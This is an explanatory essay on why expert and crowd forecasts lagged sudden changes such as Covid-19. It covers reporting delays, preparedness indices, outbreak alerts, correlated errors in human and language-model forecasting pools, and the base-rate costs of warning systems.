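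Their failure to revise the 3% is harder to defend. Two weeks later they still saw no reason to change it, according to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. By then the count outside China was about 15,000, and another two weeks of growth at the same pace would have taken the world total well past 200,000. On March 13, the commentary published with their forecast assumed a roughly constant number of new cases each day and arrived at 190,000, though it warned that the rise could be faster. The world total was growing by only about 6% a day because it included 81,000 Chinese cases, a count that had almost stopped increasing, while the count in the rest of the world was growing by nearly 20% a day.

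In June, *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) presented the forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 cases as a success because the count passed 200,000 only one day early. The superforecasters' central estimate in February was fairly close, since WHO reported about 234,000 cases on March 20, but they were far too confident in it. A 3% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible.

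Investors were also late, though they reacted before the superforecasters did. The Dow Jones index peaked on February 12 and the S&P 500 on February 19, nearly four weeks after the Wuhan lockdown. The S&P 500 lost more than 11% in the last week of February, as Italy's outbreak became known, although Slate Star Codex says prices did not really plummet until mid-March. The index bottomed out on March 23, 34% below its peak. By August it had set a new record while the pandemic continued, because share prices reflect expected profits and government support as well as disease.

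### Forecast ranges and outcomes

Several of the outcomes below come from *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021), which also reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. The worldwide figures are the final Metaculus forecasts for *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred before* (2020) and *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel* (2020).

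| Quantity | Forecasters and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases by March 22 | Modelers, March 16–17 | 80% range: 7,061–24,180 | 33,404 |
| US cases by March 29 | Modelers, March 16–17 | 80% range: 10,500–81,500 | 139,061 |
| US deaths in 2020 | Modelers, March 16–17 | About 195,000 | 336,802 to 379,705, depending on the source |
| UK deaths in 2020 | British experts, April | Median 30,000 | 75,346 |
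| Infections worldwide before 2021 | Metaculus, by March 28 | Median 331 million, 50% range from 64 million to over 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Deaths worldwide before 2021 | Metaculus, by November 1 | Median 2.0 million, 50% range 1.5–2.9 million | 5.1 million |

All the central forecasts were too low. The last one was close to the number of deaths governments had confirmed, which was under two million. The higher figure is a later estimate that includes deaths nobody had recorded as Covid-19.

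The modelers' median forecast of US cases for the coming weekend was 51% too low on average in the first four surveys. Over the remaining nine it was off by only 2.5% on average, but that average understates the typical error because errors in opposite directions cancel. The first of those nine forecasts was at least 28% too low. McAndrew and Reich also report that all thirteen of the pool's 90% ranges contained the outcome. The misses in the table don't contradict this, because they concern the narrower 80% ranges. Thirteen out of thirteen is weak evidence that the pool was too cautious, since a perfectly calibrated pool would achieve it about a quarter of the time.

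Individual experts were much more overconfident than the pool. For March 29, 15 of the 18 modelers gave highest estimates below the true count. Averaging their distributions gave a wider range because it kept their disagreements, but that range was still too low. The 15 misses shouldn't count as separate failures, because the modelers were all answering the same question. In a discussion of *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert*, a commenter imagined many people giving 80% ranges for the roll of a 100-sided die. If they all sensibly answer 10 to 90, the result will fall in everyone's range or in nobody's. Judging calibration takes many different questions, and adding experts to one question does not help much.

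The modelers did better on the most important question. In mid-March, when Covid-19 had killed fewer than 100 Americans, they gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. Two weeks later, a computer model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. An official deciding whether to prepare for a disaster would have learned more from the modelers' long-range forecast than from their forecast for the coming weekend.

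Experts forecast UK deaths better than the public did, but most of them still missed. Recchia and colleagues asked both groups for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the answer, and only 36% of experts and 10% of the public gave a range that contained the number of UK deaths. Recchia and colleagues also describe a German survey from mid-March in which the public's median forecast for the whole year was passed by actual deaths after 16 days.

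By late April, practiced amateurs were forecasting better than the modelers. On four questions about US case counts and similar quantities, Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.30 for its volunteers and 0.66 for the experts, on a 0-to-2 scale where lower is better. New infections take more than a week to appear in the case count, so a one-week forecast depends mostly on how many people already have the virus. The amateurs therefore didn't do better because they understood politics better, as a comment on another copy of *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert* points out. Four questions is a small sample, and growth had slowed by then, which made the task much easier than it had been in early March.

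### Why a late count misleads

Suppose cases double every three days and reports arrive ten days late. In ten days, cases grow by a factor of 2^(10/3), or about 10, so the true number is always about ten times the reported one.

| Day | Reported cases | True cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A mayor who plans to close schools at 1,000 reported cases will do so on day 20, when there are really 10,000 cases. If the mayor hesitated for three days, there would be 20,000. Even if the closure stopped every new infection at once, reported cases would keep climbing from 1,000 to 10,000 over the next ten days, and the mayor might conclude that the closure had failed.

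With steady growth the same delay does little harm. If a city adds 100 cases a day, a ten-day-old report is always 1,000 cases short, and that gap matters less as the total rises. With exponential growth the gap grows as fast as the outbreak. (The same applies to other fast-growing quantities that people measure late, including AI capabilities between tests.)

Forecasters can correct for the delay if they know the growth rate, but small errors in that rate greatly change the estimate. When 100 cases have been reported, the true number is about 570 if cases double every four days and about 3,200 if they double every two days.

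In March 2020, confirmed American cases grew slightly faster than those in the example. They rose from 62 on March 1 to 1,678 on March 15 and 163,199 on March 31, doubling every 2.9 days in the first half of the month and every 2.4 days in the second. Part of the increase came from wider testing, since laboratories had few working tests early on and mostly used them on travelers.

Official counts missed most infections. *Estimating the cumulative incidence of COVID-19 in the United States* estimates that between 2.3 and 4.8 million Americans had fallen ill by April 4, compared with 311,000 confirmed cases. The modelers knew the count was incomplete. In March and April they estimated that officials had found between 6% and 16% of infections, which matched computer models of the time. But some researchers who revisited the question in 2021 thought the share might have been as low as 0.1% in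 early March. The modelers' estimates matched the computer models partly because both relied on the same poor data.

### The preparedness ranking

Experts had also judged in advance which countries would cope best. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability. The United States ranked first and Britain second.

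Both countries had high death rates in 2020. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the ranking with Covid-19 deaths per million people up to July 1. The correlation was 0.31, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. The result was similar for the Joint External Evaluation, a comparable WHO assessment. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82, but their agreement had been little reason for confidence. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies that tested the index concluded that it had failed.

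The index's defenders reply that the death counts were not comparable. Rich countries have older populations, tested more people and recorded causes of death more carefully. Many also have busy airports, so the virus reached them early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain for longer, and the result depends on the end date. Early in the pandemic the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was 0.52. By the end of 2020 it had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates, as the index's designers would have hoped.

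Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level, is a better measure because it does not depend on testing. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The relationship mostly lost statistical significance when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, so the index may have measured wealth more than preparedness. It also scored the laboratories, plans and laws a country had, not whether its leaders would use them in time. The index's broadest conclusion, that no country was fully prepared, was correct.

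### The alerts of late December

A few people and computer systems noticed the outbreak before any forecasting site had a question about it.

| System | Date in 2019 | Signal | Who acted | Earlier alerts that came to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED, an email service run by disease specialists | December 30 | A Wuhan health notice about unexplained pneumonia, circulating on social media | WHO staff saw the post and asked China for information | No known count, but it sends several reports a day |
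| HealthMap, software at Boston Children's Hospital | December 30 | An online news report | Hardly anyone, since the software rated the alert as only moderately serious | No known count |
| BlueDot, a Canadian company | December 31 | News reports, combined with airline data | The company warned its clients | No known count |
| Taiwan's health officials | December 31 | Online posts about SARS-like cases in Wuhan | Officials checked passengers on flights from Wuhan the same day | At least two full responses, in 2013 and 2016, to diseases that never spread widely there |

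ProMED depends on human judgment. Its roughly 80,000 subscribers and a network of local observers send in reports, and specialists decide what to publish. According to *Considerations for an Individual-Level Population Notification System for Pandemic Response*, it was the first to report SARS, MERS, Ebola and Zika outbreaks. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compared three disease surveillance systems. ProMED was the fastest, but it beat the official notification by only one day.

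*Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19/severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus* describes how BlueDot's software scans news in 65 languages, airline ticketing data and reports of animal disease, and how epidemiologists check the results before clients see them. The company also listed the 20 most common destinations of travelers from Wuhan, including Bangkok, where officials found the first case outside China on January 13.

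Wuhan's health commission published a statement on the same day that BlueDot issued its alert. Reviews such as *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI* still credit BlueDot with a lead of about a week over official sources, but that is true only for later announcements by international agencies. *An Analysis of Body Language of Patients Using Artificial Intelligence*, which covers medical AI more broadly, says much of the press coverage exaggerated the tool and undervalued human scientists.

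These alerts reported something unusual in Wuhan, but none forecast a pandemic, and many small outbreaks that also look unusual end by themselves. ProMED had sent out tens of thousands of reports since 1994, and in that time only one new disease, the 2009 swine flu, had caused a pandemic. WHO had declared five formal emergencies before Covid-19, for swine flu, polio, Zika and two Ebola outbreaks, and only swine flu became a pandemic. The other four were serious, so it would be unfair to call them false alarms, but a government that prepared for a pandemic each time would have been wrong four times in five.

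Taiwan acted on similarly weak evidence because its first step took little effort. A doctor at its disease control agency saw the posts in the early hours of December 31. That day the agency wrote to WHO and its counterpart in China, and inspectors began boarding planes from Wuhan. Taiwan opened its epidemic command center on January 20, one day before it confirmed its first case, and later closed its borders to most foreigners. By the end of 2020, seven of its almost 24 million people had died of Covid-19.

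SARS had killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, so its officials had plans and legal powers ready. Being an island also helped Taiwan. Early border controls were not enough in Italy, which stopped flights from China on January 31 and three weeks later had the worst outbreak in Europe.

### Swine flu, Ebola and acting on low odds

In April 2009, a new flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. HealthMap picked up one of the earliest signs of it in news reports, according to *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring*. WHO declared a pandemic that June. In July, British officials published a worst-case estimate of 65,000 deaths in the UK, where 457 people eventually died. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about six million. The following year, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO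 and governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear.

The virus spread as widely as feared, reaching nearly every country, but it was less severe. Later estimates of 150,000 to 575,000 deaths worldwide are similar to those for an ordinary flu season, although more of the victims were young. The British figure was also a worst case for planners, which many newspapers reported as a prediction.

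In 2020, an article archived by News Sniffer reported that infectious-disease experts expected a pandemic, possibly on the scale of the 1957 flu, which killed more than a million people. It added that scientists had overestimated epidemics before, including in 2009. Researchers had also overestimated Ebola in 2014. Only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and even four of seven "best case" scenarios were too pessimistic. Experts then underestimated the 2020 pandemic, and Recchia and colleagues point out that their ranges were too narrow in both cases.

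Slate Star Codex argues that officials and journalists should have acted even if they accepted the forecasters' low odds. Covid-19 was hard to predict, but a 10% chance of disaster would have justified stopping large gatherings, and "ten percent chance of a devastating pandemic" would have been an alarming headline. The essay praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare in February 2020. Tufekci had also warned about Ebola in 2014, quoting an official projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. On this view, both warnings were right because preparing made sense on the evidence available.

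The argument is convincing for measures that cost little, such as Taiwan's flight inspections or buying masks. It is weaker for measures such as closing schools, which do a lot of harm if the danger never arrives. A measure that would prevent losses of 20 times its cost is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 5%. If it would prevent losses of only three times its cost, the chance must be above 33%. Warnings may also prevent the outcome they predict. Some of the aid that contained Ebola in West Africa arrived because of the alarming projections, which is part of the reason there were 30,000 cases rather than a million.

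### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

Testing sewage can shorten the delay that made case counts misleading. Infected people shed the virus whether or not they see a doctor, and levels in wastewater often rise several days before confirmed cases do. In the example above, cutting the delay from ten days to five would reduce the undercount from tenfold to about threefold. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began building a national wastewater network in 2020, and it also samples wastewater from aircraft. But most tests look for known viruses. Finding a new one requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and is still much less common.

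The systems that scan news have also grown. According to *Elements of Viral Outbreak Preparedness*, WHO's platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, takes in data from ProMED and HealthMap. Newer tools such as EPIWATCH use AI to search for outbreaks. These systems can access far more text than in 2019, including more rumors and misinformation, so human reviewers still have to decide which signals matter.

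The International Health Regulations, the treaty that requires countries to tell WHO about dangerous outbreaks, changed on September 19, 2025. Until then WHO could formally declare only one level of emergency. The amended rules add a higher level, "pandemic emergency", for diseases that are spreading widely or are likely to, and that threaten to overwhelm health systems. This gives governments a clearer signal, but WHO still depends on countries to report promptly and cannot investigate inside a country without its consent.

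The United States, which had been WHO's largest donor, rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the organization in January 2026. In 2025 the Trump administration also closed the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for disease surveillance in many poor countries. That year it also proposed cutting the CDC's wastewater program from about $125 million a year to $25 million. At ProMED, many moderators had already stopped work in August 2023 in a dispute over unpaid wages and a plan to charge subscribers.

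## Why pooled judgment lags when conditions change suddenly

Before the recession, the wars and the pandemic, pooled estimates often rose later than the evidence seems, in hindsight, to have justified. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the early signs of a real change also appear when no change follows. The rest came from how people formed their forecasts and how organizations combined them.

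### The delay that no reasoner can avoid

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a regime change is under way, and a signal arrives that is five times more likely during a change than in ordinary conditions. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each such signal multiplies the odds of a change by five, provided the signals are independent.

| Signals so far | Odds of a change | Probability |
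|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |

The first signal is weak evidence that a change is under way. Suppose a change is under way in ten of 1,000 cases. If the signal appears in half of those ten and in a tenth of the other 990, it appears in five cases with a change and 99 without one.

A perfect reasoner would therefore still think a change unlikely after two signals. If one signal arrives each month, the estimate passes 50% in the third month, and the low forecasts of the first two months are not mistakes. If the signals are weaker and each only doubles the odds, it takes seven of them to raise the estimate from 1% to above 50%.

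Pooling adds to the delay if the pooled forecast is still 5% when the members' combined evidence supports 56%. In real cases nobody knows exactly how strong each signal was, so historians can only estimate how much of a delay was avoidable. The superforecasters' 3% forecast in February 2020 may have been close to a fair reading of the evidence, but they should not have left it unchanged through two weeks of exponential growth.

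### Shared errors

Averaging cancels errors only where they differ. Let *s*² be the variance of one expert's error and *r* the correlation between any two experts' errors. Each error then has a part that everyone shares, with variance *rs*², and a private part, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging *n* experts leaves the shared part alone and divides the private part by *n*:

variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

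When the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average error is 0.307 times that of a single expert. The group is therefore equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts (1/0.307), and adding a million more with the same correlation would not raise that above 3.4. If a typical expert is off by 10 percentage points, the average of all 100 is typically off by 5.5 points, compared with one point if their errors were independent. Before recessions, the errors of private forecasters and the IMF had a correlation above 0.9, so the two forecasts together were barely more informative than one.

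The correlation between forecasters' errors can also rise suddenly. Suppose 100 economists all assume that an old trend will continue, and each adds an independent error of about one point. While the trend holds, their average is off by about 0.1 points. If growth then falls four points below the trend, their average is off by about four points, and averaging has removed almost none of the error. A long record of accurate averages is therefore weak evidence of how well the same panel will forecast after a trend breaks.

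### Lost minorities

People rarely all learn of a change at once. Suppose ten of 100 forecasters know something important and say 90%, while the other 90 say 5%. The first row below shows the pooled forecast, and the other rows show how it changes as the news spreads.

| Forecasters who know | Median | Mean | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 5% | 13.5% | 8% |
| 30 of 100 | 5% | 30.5% | 20% |
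| 45 of 100 | 5% | 43% | 35% |
| 55 of 100 | 90% | 52% | 47% |

The median does not move until half the group knows that conditions have changed, and then it jumps. The mean rises steadily, but at first it looks like mild concern throughout the group. In November 2007, a fifth of the National Association for Business Economics panel put the risk of recession at 50% or more, but the panel's headline growth forecast did not change. Changing how the estimates are combined does not help if superiors remove the dissenting view first, as happened in Israel.

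However, there is good reason to discount minorities, since ten cranks who say 90% about every danger would produce the same first row. Past forecasts can help separate cranks from informed people on questions that recur, but there are none to check for a change without precedent.

### Slow revision

If forecasters used all the information they had, only news would change their forecasts. Nobody can predict news, so one revision should not help to predict the next. Nordhaus (1987) tested this in *Forecasting Efficiency*, using forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, a revision tended to precede another in the same direction. An and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of national growth.

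Slow individuals only partly explain the lag. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual economists typically overreact to news while their consensus underreacts. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose everyone expects 3% growth, but the true figure has dropped to zero. Each economist sees a different, noisy estimate of growth, and the noise is large enough that the best forecast is halfway between 3% and that estimate. The estimates average zero, but the forecasts average 1.5%. If the economists overreact and move 60% of the way to their estimates, the consensus is still 1.2%. Someone who could see all the estimates would forecast about zero. Each economist is right to be cautious about one noisy estimate, but averaging the forecasts removes most of the noise without removing the caution.

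Old forecasts slow a pool further. If a random fifth of members updates each week, only 49% will have responded to a piece of news after three weeks, and the median may not move until the fourth. This helps explain why keeping only the newest fifth of forecasts improved accuracy so much in the experiment by Dana and colleagues.

### Scores and reputations

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities on average, but for rare events the reward is tiny. If a forecaster believes the chance of a disaster is 1% but reports 0.1%, their expected Brier score is only 0.8% worse than if they had reported 1%. Their expected logarithmic score, which is −ln(*p*) when they gave probability *p* to what happened, is 25% worse.

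Careers are also short compared with the gaps between disasters. If an event has a 2% chance each year, there is an 82% chance that it will not happen in the next ten years, and if it doesn't, an analyst who dismissed it every year will have a better record than one who gave the correct 2%. Eli Zeira, Israel's head of military intelligence, gained this kind of credit by doubting the war scare of spring 1973. After a long quiet period, any pool that weights members by past accuracy gives extra weight to people who predicted no change. About a week before Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus's weighted forecast was 14 percentage points lower than the plain median.

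Some rewards have the opposite effect. A contest that honors only the winner encourages long shots, as Ryan Kupyn's winning bets on a Russian invasion showed. The missed booms suggest that incentives probably account for less of the delay than shared assumptions and slow revision do.

### Experts' forecasts over 25 years

Some kinds of change seem to be predictable. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The Brier scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale.

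| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Brier score, experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Brier score, non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Non-experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

The nuclear specialists identified more of the real risks with fewer false alarms, but knowledge of border disputes gave no advantage. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. A plausible explanation is that building a bomb takes years of visible engineering, while a border can move after one political collapse. Pooling helped on both subjects, especially for forecasts 25 years ahead, where it helped most.

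The evidence is thin because the specialists' success rests on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. That is a serious flaw for studying sudden change because, under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives.

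The forecasters also raised their estimates too little for longer periods. A constant 10% risk in each five-year period adds up to 41% over 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Most people who started at 10% or more gave lower long-term estimates than this formula implied, though the nuclear specialists came closest to it.

A good forecasting record on nuclear war can depend heavily on luck. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of one within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No war came, so the specialists had the better average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions, 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had started within the first ten years, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it penalizes people much more for dismissing a catastrophe that then happens.

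### Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, objects to the choice of score and also argues that the probability of a defined event is often the wrong thing to estimate, because the damage depends on how far the outcome goes past the threshold that defines the event.

The argument is strongest for quantities with fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A standard model for them is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding a large value *x* is

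P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α,

where *m* is the smallest possible value and a lower α means a fatter tail. When α is above 1, the average of all outcomes beyond a threshold *K* is *K*α/(α − 1). Imagine two threats that each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. If α is 3, the average toll in those cases is 1.5 million. If α is 1.1, it is 11 million. A forecaster who says 1% for both is perfectly calibrated, but the second threat deserves far more preparation. In the same way, the February 2020 question about more than 200,000 Covid-19 cases would have had the same answer at 234,000 cases as at 20 million.

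In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers respond to a paper in which Taleb and co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade". They say they never claimed their tournaments measured extreme risks. The intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon be resolved, and question writers chose events they thought 10% to 90% likely.

Tetlock and colleagues separate forecasting skill from the choice of when to raise an alarm. On their illustrative curves, superforecasters who catch half of all events raise false alarms in 16% of uneventful cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters who catch the same share. To catch 99% of events, superforecasters must accept a false alarm rate of 90%. People who fear ruin can choose that 99% hit rate, and better forecasting still reduces false alarms at any given hit rate. Tetlock and colleagues argue that without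 some estimate of probability, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to a particle accelerator.

In their response, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue that expert judgment fails to reflect extreme risks and that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations.

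Taleb is right that one probability cannot describe an exposure, but a panel could partly fix this by estimating the chances of several outcomes, such as more than 200,000, two million and 20 million cases. Checking those estimates is much harder. If forecasters answer 100 questions about events that each have a true 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, so even after a long tournament we can barely tell a good forecaster of rare disasters from a complacent one. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping.

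The two sides disagree less about what to do. Tetlock and colleagues agree that societies should make many more contingency plans, but they say plans are expensive, so governments need probabilities to choose between them. They suggest using tournaments to forecast smaller events that may precede a disaster, such as naval clashes before a great-power war. Resilience (spare hospital capacity, reserve troops, bank capital) would then cover the dangers that nobody can forecast well.

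### Pushing the average away from 50%

Extremizing makes up for what individual forecasters do not know, and it also corrects a statistical distortion. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random errors pull an average toward 50%, because a person who thinks the chance is 2% can err much further upward than downward.

Which way to push matters enormously before a regime change. In the earlier example, with ten informed forecasters out of 100, the average of log-odds was 8%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, show that the average should move away from the prior, the estimate people would give without any special information. The factor they derive approaches 1.73 for large groups. Applied to log-odds, the rule is

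new log-odds = prior + 1.73 × (average − prior).

The ordinary version uses a prior of 50%, which has log-odds of zero, so a pooled forecast of 8% counts as a confident "no" and drops to 1.5%. If the right prior is 1%, the same 8% is a sign that people have learned something alarming, and the forecast rises to 30%.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested the idea on 899 Metaculus questions. Averaging log-odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, gave a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing from 50% improved the score to 0.111, and extremizing from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", improved it to 0.106. The last result slightly overstates the benefit because the 36% came from the same questions. The post recommends using a historical rate only where it stays roughly constant, a condition that a regime change violates.

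Extremizing is also unsuitable when everyone on a panel has seen the same evidence. If the panel shares a mistaken assumption, extremizing would only make it more confident in that assumption.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Drazen Prelec of MIT and two colleagues published a rule intended to find the right answer even when only a minority knows it. People give their own answer and estimate how many others will agree. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the rule selects it. In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule produced about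 a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

Suppose ten of 100 analysts say a war is coming. The other 90 expect 2% of their colleagues to say so, and the ten expect 10%. The average prediction is 2.8%, but the actual share is 10%, so "war" is surprisingly popular.

However, ten cranks who know they are in the minority would produce the same figures. In the Philadelphia example, the minority is right because its members know a fact and know that others don't, but before a war or a recession, people often disagree about evidence they have all seen. The rule also selects an answer without giving a probability. It could help in choosing which dissenters to interview, but it would be a poor basis for deciding to mobilize an army.

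### Publishing the spread

The simplest fix is to publish all the estimates. If ten forecasts are 90% and 90 are 5%, a reader who sees them all can ask the ten forecasters what they know, while a reader who sees only the 13.5% average has no reason to ask. Publishing the estimates requires no prior or formula, and it would also have shown that the panels were divided in early 2008.

However, readers can misuse a spread of estimates by treating any disagreement as ignorance, which throws away information that the median would have kept. In a talk published by Edge (2015), Tetlock discussed the meeting at which President Obama asked advisers whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. By Tetlock's account, the estimates ran from about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%, and Obama concluded that it was a coin flip. The reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates are probably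 more useful than the range itself, since they show whether the outliers have evidence that the others lack. The economists' forecasts of 2007 and 2008 also suggest that disagreement by itself is not an early warning.

### Pools of language models

Researchers can now replace human forecasters with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and collect thousands of forecasts almost at once. Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a large pool of models contains far fewer independent opinions than its size implies.

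In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that require a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and 30 answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. When the models debated, their answers moved 93% closer together, but the error they shared did not change, so agreement grew without any real gain in accuracy. The models were small and freely downloadable, and the questions concerned quantities, not future events.

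Shared mistakes also appear in larger systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, so on about 14% the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

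The best-known figure for forecasts of real events is probably too alarming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two people independently guessed the probability of heads on a series of coin tosses, with guesses scattered around 50% by a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 by this measure, so the 0.77 does not show that the models reason alike.

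*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, tested five models on 113 questions and tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best combination used four different models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference, because each could replace the other.

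How the forecasts are combined also matters more than the number of models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, without web search, about 94 events that happened after their training ended. Their plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A formula trained on earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the group's, rather than to the most accurate ones, and for nine of the 15 it lowered the pooled forecast when the model raised its own. These weights depend on the models continuing to make mistakes in the same pattern, so a regime change could make them harmful.

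Small, well-chosen combinations have done better. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found pairs of weaker models that matched or beat the strongest single model in 11 of 16 comparisons, but adding more models did not reliably help. By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that every group tested in a contest to predict the success of new ventures, including one of all 20 models, did worse than the best single model.

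Models may also share the blind spots of the people whose writing they learned from. Across five subject areas, Spiro found that the models tended to err in the same direction as human forecasters had before ChatGPT appeared, although five areas are too few to be sure. If models do share these blind spots, adding them to a human panel would add less independent judgment than one would expect from their number. Spiro found no clear sign that models had influenced Metaculus forecasts, but the test could easily have missed a small effect.

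Using different models can reduce shared errors, and so can giving them different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that agents that each received a different part of the evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more substantially than agents that all read the same material.

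## Which warning designs have caught sudden changes, and at what cost

Pooling expert judgments cannot remove errors that the experts share, so many governments and scientists also watch indicators. But because sudden changes are rare, even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms.

Suppose 1,000 towns each have a 2% chance of a flood this year. An alarm catches 80% of floods and also goes off in 10% of the towns that stay dry. Twenty towns flood, and 16 of them get an alarm, but so do 98 of the 980 dry towns. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are right.

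| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Yearly chance of the event | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 14% |
| 100% | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 80% | 1% | 2% | 62% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Catching every flood would barely help, because almost all the alarms come from dry towns. Cutting the false alarm rate helps far more.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the response costs and how much damage it prevents. If a flood does $10 million of damage and a town can halve that by moving valuables upstairs for $100,000, responding to all 114 alarms costs $11 million and saves $80 million. If halving the damage instead requires a $1 million evacuation, responding to all of them costs $114 million, which is $34 million more than it saves.

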